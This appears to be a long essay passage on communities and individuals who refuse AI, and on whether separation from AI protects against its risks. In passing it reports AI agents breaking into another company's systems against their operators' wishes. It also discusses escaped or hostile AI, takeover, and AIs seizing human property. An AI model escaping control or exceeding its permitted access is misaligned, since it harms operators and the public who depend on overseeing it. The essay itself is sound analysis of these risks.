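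The Amish don't always follow their own rules. Ems often met members who owned cell phones although their church forbade it. One minister, Noah, had a smartphone and a Facebook account and thought that how a person used a technology mattered more than whether they used it. Ems sees this as part of a continuing discussion between members and leaders about the proper use of a tool, not as hypocrisy. She says leaders often have more influence through these conversations than through formal rules. A less sympathetic observer might say that the cell phone ban had failed and the ministers were making the best of it. In either case, counting violations wouldn't show whether the community still had the social life it was trying to protect.

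For AI, the only available estimate concerns Holmes County, Ohio, which has one of the largest Amish settlements. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* reports that Marcus Yoder of the local Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center thinks that fewer than half of the Amish there have internet access and that fewer than 10 percent of those who do have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000 people, this gives:

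40,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2,000

So at most about 2,000 people, or 5 percent, would have tried it. This is one person's guess, and people whose church disapproves of AI may not tell him they use it. It also leaves out anyone who reached AI without the internet. Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old whose church bans smartphones, called ChatGPT's telephone line from his flip phone to research an excavating machine for his employer.

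Even if Yoder's figure is several times too low, far fewer Amish than other Americans have tried AI. Their churches' older rules on computers and smartphones keep AI away from many people who may never have considered it, so most Amish didn't necessarily decide against it. Churches in Holmes County may not have had to decide on AI yet, and business owners are already using it to improve emails and review contracts.

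### People who refuse on their own

Some secular abstainers object to AI's electricity use, its effect on jobs, or the way companies trained it on books and pictures without asking the people who made them. Others dislike what it produces or want to do their own thinking.

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and essayist, gives a broader reason in *Against the Machine* (2025). He argues that technology, money and state power have combined into a system that cuts people off from nature, their homes and God. He recommends a kind of asceticism, in which some people leave technological society as far as they can and others stay but refuse particular devices. Kingsnorth is an Orthodox Christian, but he chose his limits himself. He rejects a great deal of technology but still publishes his essays through an online newsletter.

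There is little data on how many people refuse AI on principle. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 27 percent of Americans had never used AI tools. The share who refuse on principle could be higher, because that figure excludes people who tried ChatGPT once and then gave it up. But most of the 27 percent may not be principled abstainers, since many may simply see no need for a chatbot. To count abstainers, a pollster would have to ask people whether they avoid AI deliberately, and why.

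A person who refuses AI on her own lacks the support that a Haredi or Amish community provides. Nobody sells her an approved phone or filters her search results. If her employer requires AI, she can't point to a religious rule, and her friends may see her refusal as a quirk. But she can change her mind without losing her family or her children's school.

Online communities have more control because they can delete what members post. In December 2022 Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT. Many of these answers looked right but were wrong, and they arrived faster than volunteers could check them. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting submissions after receiving hundreds of machine-written stories in a month. Its editor wanted stories written by people, but he also had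 to sort through the machine-written ones to find them.

In *AI Rules?* (2025), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues examined the rules of more than 300,000 Reddit forums. Few had rules about AI, but the number that did more than doubled in about a year. These rules were more common in large forums and in those about art or celebrities, and moderators usually justified them by citing concerns about quality and authenticity. This is some of the best evidence on the motives for such rules, although it covers the people who write them rather than everyone who has to follow them.

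These forums ban only AI-generated content, unlike the Haredi bans, which restrict the use of AI itself. A member of an art forum can use a chatbot as long as she posts her own drawings. Even this narrower rule may be hard to enforce, because moderators can't reliably tell whether a person wrote a text. In 2023 Stack Overflow's owners restricted the removal of suspected AI answers, partly because they thought moderators were deleting too much human work, and many moderators went on strike.

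Some people would like whole societies to adopt parts of the Amish method. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* describes an essay by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who asks for an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what people want AI to do for them and whether the benefits justify the drawbacks. Such a conversation would be harder to hold across a country than in a church district, where members know one another and expect to live together for decades. Most of the participants would be strangers, and many would keep using AI in the meantime.

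### Members who didn't choose the rule

People who join an art forum accept its rules and can easily leave, but a girl born into a Hasidic family didn't agree to avoid AI and may have no source of advice besides AI that is independent of her community.

Malki, a 21-year-old Israeli, told Spiriton that she had grown up believing the outside world was full of monsters. Her parents were trying to marry her off quickly when she began to use AI. She asked it about work, relationships and how to tell her parents that she was leaving Haredi society. She had been too frightened to contact the organizations that help people leave, and did so only a year after she left. An effective filter would have blocked her access to AI, which she trusted for advice.

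The usual defense is that communities have a right to live by their own beliefs, which is how Shas defends kosher phones. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the philosopher Chandran Kukathas argues that a community may govern its members strictly if they are free to leave, because those who stay accept its authority. Susan Moller Okin challenged this kind of argument in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), arguing that girls in traditional groups often have the strongest reasons to leave and the least ability to do so. Even with a right to leave, it is hard for someone to go if she has no money, education or outside help.

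The Amish give members some choice by baptizing them as adults, who can decide whether to accept the church's rules. Baptized members can be shunned for breaking those rules, but young people who never join are not. Amish children usually leave school after eighth grade, though, so most make this choice with only an eighth-grade education. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish children to leave school this early. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the courts should also ask what the children themselves wanted.

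Defenders can also answer that children elsewhere have no more choice. Parents decide which devices their children may use, and New York and Los Angeles keep generative AI from their pupils without asking them. A Jewish Journal essay observes that wider society usually adopts new technology without much public discussion or any sense of choice. A child who grows up with a chatbot on her phone didn't choose that either. Chatbots also aren't neutral advisers, and a Haredi father could reasonably object when a foreign company's product tells his son to join the army.

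This reply is fairly persuasive about limits on young children, but less so about limits on an 18-year-old whose parents want her to marry, because she may need outside information to decide whether to stay. It also doesn't justify every way of enforcing a rule. A school that expels a boy because his father has an unfiltered phone punishes him for something he didn't do, and requiring people to report their neighbors makes it dangerous to ask for help. A community could keep AI out of its schools and promote phones that block it without either practice, though more of its members would probably then use AI in private.

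## Does the argument for separation hold?

People who want to keep AI out rarely write down their whole case, but it rests on five premises:

1. Advanced AI may do grave harm.
2. People who did not agree to that risk may refuse it.
3. A barrier lowers the harm to the people behind it.
4. Those people can keep the barrier up.
5. The barrier's cost is acceptable.

If any of these five premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, and a premise can hold for one barrier but not another. All five are fairly easy to defend for a town that wants to avoid a data center's noise, but much harder to defend together for a town that wants to be safe from an AI system that nobody can switch off.

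### Should fear guide policy?

Few people dispute that advanced AI may do grave harm. AI agents have already broken into another company's systems against their operator's wishes, and the median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent. Nobody can check that number against past cases, so it could be far too high. But the premise would still hold if the risk were one in a thousand, a fiftieth of that median. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, and if one in a thousand crashed, there would be about 100 crashes daily and hardly anyone would board.

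People disagree more about whose judgment of the danger should count. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that governments shouldn't simply follow public fear, because people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it and often ignore how unlikely it is. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. Sunstein would give more authority to experts who are shielded from politics and weigh the costs and benefits of each rule. He also warns that precautions carry their own risks. A hospital that forbids AI because the software makes mistakes also loses its help in catching other mistakes.

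In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues answered that people's fears also reflect their idea of a good society. Someone who cares a lot about equality may see danger in a powerful new industry where an admirer of free enterprise sees very little. If so, handing the decision to experts corrects factual mistakes but also removes the public's values from the law. Kahan and colleagues concede that this second effect might be the best defense of Sunstein's plan, since political fights over whose values the law endorses can be divisive and illiberal.

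In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that these cultural differences result from people's limited ability to reason about risk, partly because people pick up fears from those around them. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained that a real commitment to democracy forbids dismissing public views on those grounds.

Both sides are right about some fears of AI. The Haredi leader who wants people to work out a Torah talk for themselves isn't making a factual error that an engineer could correct. But the size of the extinction risk is a question of fact, and the risk doesn't grow because 73 percent of poll respondents are concerned about human survival. Sunstein's "misfearing" also includes neglecting serious risks, so his view doesn't always favor lighter rules. A voter who thinks extinction is likely but leaves AI off her list of important issues may be making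 that mistake.

Even if everyone agreed on the odds, they would still have to decide how much risk is worth taking for better medicine or cheaper software, and technical training doesn't settle that. Sunstein's method, cost-benefit analysis, also works poorly here because it requires a probability. Nobody can measure the probability of loss of control, and many of the people best placed to estimate it work for AI companies. Sunstein himself makes an exception in *Laws of Fear* for potential catastrophes whose probability is unknown, accepting precautions that don't cost too much or create serious new risks. He and his critics may therefore disagree less about loss of control than their exchange suggests.

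### Refusing a risk that falls on everyone

A patient can refuse an operation without affecting anyone else's treatment, but a company can't limit the risk of losing control of an AI system to the people who accept that risk. If the company builds the system, it also exposes those who object, and if they stop it, everyone else has to go without the system.

A rule that nobody may impose a risk on another person without consent would forbid many ordinary activities, including driving, which endangers pedestrians, and flying, which endangers people in the houses below. The rule would also count against a ban on AI, because a patient who might have been saved by a drug discovered with AI never consented to the ban.

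Voting doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the voters and the people at risk are different groups. In September 2026, 48 percent of Americans wanted to pause AI development. In China, 85 percent of respondents to an Ipsos survey saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. An American vote would bind only developers under American law, but the result would also affect people in China, just as a Chinese vote would affect Americans.

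The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a less demanding test. He presumes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but allows that right to be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic arguably passes, since pedestrians also depend on ambulances and delivery trucks. AI is a less clear case. An Amish farmer and an AI company's shareholder would both die if AI caused human extinction, but the shareholder has much more to gain if things go well. The farmer might still benefit from a new cancer drug, so whether AI passes depends partly on how widely the gains are shared.

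People therefore have a strong claim to stay out of AI themselves and a reasonable claim to some say over a risk they can't avoid. If the danger is global, those who refuse AI would also need a right to stop everyone else from developing it. That right is harder to defend, because other people's wishes and losses count too.

### How far each harm reaches

Austria tried to keep out a different technology, nuclear power. In November 1978, 50.5 percent of voters rejected the country's first nuclear power plant, already finished at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Eight years later, a reactor at Chernobyl exploded about 1,000 kilometers away, and Austria was among the countries outside the Soviet Union with the heaviest fallout. The vote had ruled out an accident at Zwentendorf, but it gave Austrians no control over Soviet reactors.

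AI's harms also differ in how far they spread. Data center noise fades within a few miles. How chatbots affect schoolwork depends on what schools and families allow. Job loss spreads through markets, so a translator in a town without AI loses her income if publishers elsewhere start translating with AI, and a rule against using it herself might only make her slower than her competitors. An AI system that escaped its operators could reach any connected computer, as OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

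This table applies the four kinds of barrier to each harm:

| Harm | How it spreads | Site ban | Use ban | Communal abstention | System ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center noise | Locally | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | Little effect, unless it stops construction |
| Higher electricity bills | Across a utility's region | Helps little if the center moves nearby | No effect | No effect | Little effect, unless it stops construction |
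| Students let AI do their thinking | Through schools and homes | No effect | Helps in school, less at home | Helps if members comply | No effect, if it covers only superintelligence |
| Job loss | Through markets | No effect | Protects the jobs it covers | Little effect, and may make members less competitive | Prevents losses to the banned systems, if other countries join |
| Loss of control | Globally | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helps to the extent that it covers the world's developers |

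The premise that a barrier protects the people behind it holds up well for noise and schoolwork, where the people who make the rule get most of the benefit. The premise is weakest for loss of control, the fear behind most talk of AI and extinction. The three barriers that a town, school or church can put up by itself do very little against that risk.

Hundreds of local bans might still delay a dangerous AI system by making large sites scarce, but everyone would benefit from the delay, including towns that welcomed data centers and collected taxes from them.

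### Ten developers

Some invented numbers help show what one ban could do about a global risk. Suppose that ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that these chances are independent, so one developer's luck reveals nothing about another's. The world avoids a catastrophe only if all ten avoid it. Each does so with a probability of 0.98, so the total risk is:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.183, or 18.3 percent

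If a ban removes one developer, nine remain:

1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 0.166, or 16.6 percent

So a country that shuts down its only developer lowers its people's risk by 1.7 percentage points, from 18.3 to 16.6 percent. Everyone else in the world gets the same reduction without having to do anything. If a town with no developer bans superintelligence, the ban does not directly change the risk. Halving the risk takes about five closures, which bring it down to 9.6 percent.

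The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk before the ban | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent risks of 2 percent, and one developer closes | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| All ten use one method, which has a 2 percent chance of being disastrous whoever uses it | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The shared method has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and if it is, each developer has a 20 percent chance of disaster | 8.9% | 8.7% |
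| An equally careful developer replaces the closed one | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| A less careful developer, with a 4 percent risk, replaces it | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The ban prompts four other closures | 18.3% | 9.6% |

Each original developer has a 2 percent risk in every row. Shared risks lower the total risk because the disasters overlap, but they also make closing one company less useful. AI companies train similar networks on similar text, and researchers move between them. A flaw in their common method would probably remain after any one company closed.

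Even if no new company replaced the tenth developer, the other nine might hire its staff, win its customers and work faster. If that raised each one's risk from 2 to 2.2 percent, the total risk would be 18.1 percent, and nearly all the benefit of the tenth's exit would be lost.

The last row gives supporters of small bans their best argument. Suppose closing one developer has a 10 percent chance of leading to a worldwide ban that removes the risk completely. The average reduction is then 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 18.3, or about 3.4 points, twice the direct effect. Even a city that can't close any developer might contribute. If Bloomington's ordinance had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to such a ban, it would lower the risk by about 0.018 points, a large benefit for a small city to provide to 8 billion people.

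But nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a local ban could also backfire. Fred Cate, the law professor who opposed the ordinance, told Indiana Public Media that he had sent people articles about it and all of them had laughed out loud. If ridicule makes legislators elsewhere less willing to take up the subject, the indirect effect could be negative. Nuclear-free zones sometimes added to pressure on governments, most clearly in New Zealand, so an indirect effect is possible, though it is much easier to claim one than to measure it.

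### Islands and bunkers

A community could also accept that it can't prevent a catastrophe and prepare to survive one. The best precedent is the 1918 influenza pandemic. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, cite American Samoa and New Caledonia, which had no deaths from it because of effective quarantines. In neighboring Western Samoa, where officials let a ship with infected passengers land, about a fifth of the population died.

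Quarantine worked because the virus could reach the islands only inside people, and people came only by ship. Turchin and Green consider an AI disaster with similar limits, in which a large army of military drones receives a wrong command or a computer virus and attacks people indiscriminately. A remote island without robots might stay safe long enough for the drones to run out of fuel, batteries or ammunition.

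A hostile AI that could plan would be harder to wait out. Turchin and Green suggest that it might decide small, remote groups weren't worth the resources needed to hunt them down while they posed no immediate threat, but they add that it might judge differently later. Remote islands didn't always escape notice in the Second World War. The Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen, in the far south of the Indian Ocean, to check whether Germans were hiding there.

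A good refuge is also hard to find. Turchin and Green want an island several thousand kilometers from large settlements, preferably without an airport, with food, fresh water, energy and high ground. They think a population of 100 to 1,000 would be best. The island might need defenses against looters and against refugees, who could bring disease. Of about a million islands on Earth, only a few may qualify.

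Turchin and Green also report that earlier researchers thought refuges would not help in most catastrophes, because after a small one plenty of people would survive outside the refuge, and a large enough one would kill the people inside too. Turchin and Green answer that even a one percent increase in the chance of survival is worth considering. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) are more hopeful, and argue in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that isolated refuges could keep some people alive to rebuild civilization after many catastrophes.

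That is a good reason to build a refuge, but a refuge wouldn't help most people who object to AI. A refuge of 1,000 people would hold one in every 8 million humans. It might save the species while nearly everyone who had refused the risk still died.

Communities that depend less on modern technology might have some protection from a moderate disaster. If AI agents shut down the electrical grid for a month, an Amish family that heats with wood and doesn't use grid power would cope better than a family in a Chicago apartment. The Amish family would still depend on outsiders for hospital care and for many of its customers, and living off the grid wouldn't protect it from an engineered pathogen.

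### Human-only zones

In *Life 3.0*, physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a more comfortable kind of separation, with a future Earth divided into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. The human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and machines with general intelligence at or above human level. Life there resembles life today, but with very little poverty and cures for most diseases. Superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones and have agreed among themselves to protect private property, including humans' property. The human-only zones began when groups of people agreed not to sell land there to non-humans.

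This is close to what many supporters of separation want, but Tegmark himself gives reasons it might not last. The machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people, so they wouldn't need humans. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects AIs to respect humans for having created them, but Tegmark sees no reason to assume that AIs would feel gratitude. He points out that humans use birth control even though it thwarts the "goals" of the genes that made them.

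The border could also fail without violence. Highly persuasive machines might offer people a life of luxury in exchange for land, or encourage residents to campaign for the right to sell. Tegmark notes that even a committed opponent of technology may sell some land to save a sick child. Haredi workers who removed their filters because they needed AI for their jobs faced a milder version of that choice.

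Property rights might hold if AIs had their own reasons to respect them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off with peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, and a side that attacked would lose the gains from future trades.

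Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs included in property law would have reason not to undermine it. An AI that helped seize human property would have to worry that other AIs might seize its own next.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Soares discussed at Harvard, rejects this. In it, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking his hen's eggs. AIs might be able to make agreements by inspecting one another's minds to check who was trustworthy, but humans couldn't take part. The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control of all the big decisions. The city's human residents would soon hold the real power, even if nobody could predict how they would take it.

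History gives this objection some support. In an 1868 treaty, the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. American citizens didn't conclude that their own farms were unsafe. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux compensation, so a stronger party can come to recognize a right it once ignored. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

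The trade argument also applies poorly to human-only zones. The peace Salib and Goldstein describe depends on humans having something that AIs want to buy. In Tegmark's story, the human-only zones have an economy largely separate from the machines' and nothing to sell that the machines need. At most, their residents could rely on Guive's argument, which depends on AIs seeing the seizure of human property as a threat to their own. Trading with the machines would give people more leverage but make them less separate.

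North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, is perhaps the closest existing example of such a zone. Its inhabitants reject contact with outsiders, sometimes by force, and India forbids anyone to approach. The islanders, armed with bows, could not keep out the Indian navy. Their isolation has lasted because India has chosen to respect it and has little reason to want the island.

### Could everyone stay out together?

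The surest way to avoid depending on machines to treat people well is for nobody to build them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes two of Tegmark's futures in which nobody does. In "1984", a human-run surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. In "Reversion", the whole world returns to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish.

According to sive.rs's reading notes on *Life 3.0*, Tegmark argues that broadly giving up a powerful technology would require a global totalitarian state, because if only some groups give it up, the others will eventually gain enough wealth and power to take over.

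The history of nuclear weapons suggests that he is too pessimistic. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, because countries limited their spread through treaties, inspections, pressure and security guarantees. A ban on superintelligence would have to be stricter, since one violation could be enough for disaster. But the largest AI data centers use as much power as a city, so inspectors could find them without searching every home.

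That advantage may shrink. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, it falls by a factor of about 1,000 in ten years. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would then need about 100, which could fit in an ordinary office building. Inspections would have to become more intrusive every year to enforce the same ban. A worldwide agreement could probably delay AI development without a police state, but a permanent ban might eventually require something closer to Tegmark's "1984" scenario.

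### Competition with China

CBS News attributes the weak support for a complete stop in its September poll partly to a belief that the United States needs AI to compete. This objection applies mainly to system bans. China gains almost nothing when a parole board in Ohio decides cases without software or when a congregation gives up chatbots. A single site ban also has little effect on competition if the company builds elsewhere.

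People who oppose a national ban because of China may be worried about either safety or power. The safety worry is that less careful developers would take the lead. Suppose that six of the ten imaginary developers are American and four are Chinese. If the United States closed its six, the combined risk would fall from 18.3 to 7.8 percent. Each Chinese developer's risk would have to rise from 2 to almost 5 percent to cancel the benefit. This could happen if the Chinese developers took on the Americans' staff and customers and rushed ahead. But they could also become safer, because a company with no close rival can spend longer on testing.

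The worry about power would remain even if the risk of catastrophe fell. A government with much better AI could gain a large military and economic advantage, and many Americans would not want that government to be China's. The calculation leaves out this worry. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely could reasonably consider Chinese dominance the bigger danger, while someone who thinks nobody could control superintelligence would expect the Chinese government to lose control of it too.

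An agreement that binds both countries would address both worries, which is why so many supporters of a slowdown ask for one. Without one, the objection is strong against a permanent ban by one country but weaker against a short pause by a country that is ahead.

### What people would give up

CBS News also attributes the lack of support for a complete stop to hope for medical and scientific discoveries. More workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

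For a local ban on AI use, the loss is usually limited and reversible. A school that gives up a useful reading program can buy it again next year. A global pause could delay treatments for everyone. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 600,000 lives. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive, on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by only 0.0075 percentage points:

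600,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000075

If superintelligence could prevent every death, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points to break even. Someone who accepts the 5 percent estimate might think a year of safety research could achieve that, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1 percent could not. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would favor caution. It also assumes that people use the delay well. A pause during which nobody learned how to make AI safer would lead to just as many deaths and gain little beyond the extra year.

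Critics of separation also worry about inequality. Jean-Claude Brizard fears that school bans might hold poor children back. But AI could also increase inequality if it becomes the cheaper option and only wealthier people can afford human help. Suppose a teacher costs $80,000 a year and has 20 students, or $4,000 per student, while an AI tutor costs $100 per student. A district short of money will be tempted to replace some teachers, and parents who can afford it will pay for a school that still has them. The same could happen with therapy, legal advice and care for the elderly.

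Economists use Baumol's cost disease to partly explain why human services tend to become relatively expensive. Factory workers' wages rise when machines make them more productive. Schools and nursing homes then have to pay more to keep their staff, even though a nurse can't bathe twice as many patients in an hour. AI could break this pattern if it put so many people out of work that wages fell. Human tutors would then be cheaper, but fewer families could afford them.

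The danger that only the rich will get human services is an argument for public limits on AI and against leaving each person to opt out privately. With private opt-outs, people with money can pay for a human doctor and the rest take what their insurer offers. A public school system that keeps AI out of grading gives every student a human grader. Taxpayers have to fund the human grading, and in a poor district the money might otherwise have paid for a nurse or smaller classes.
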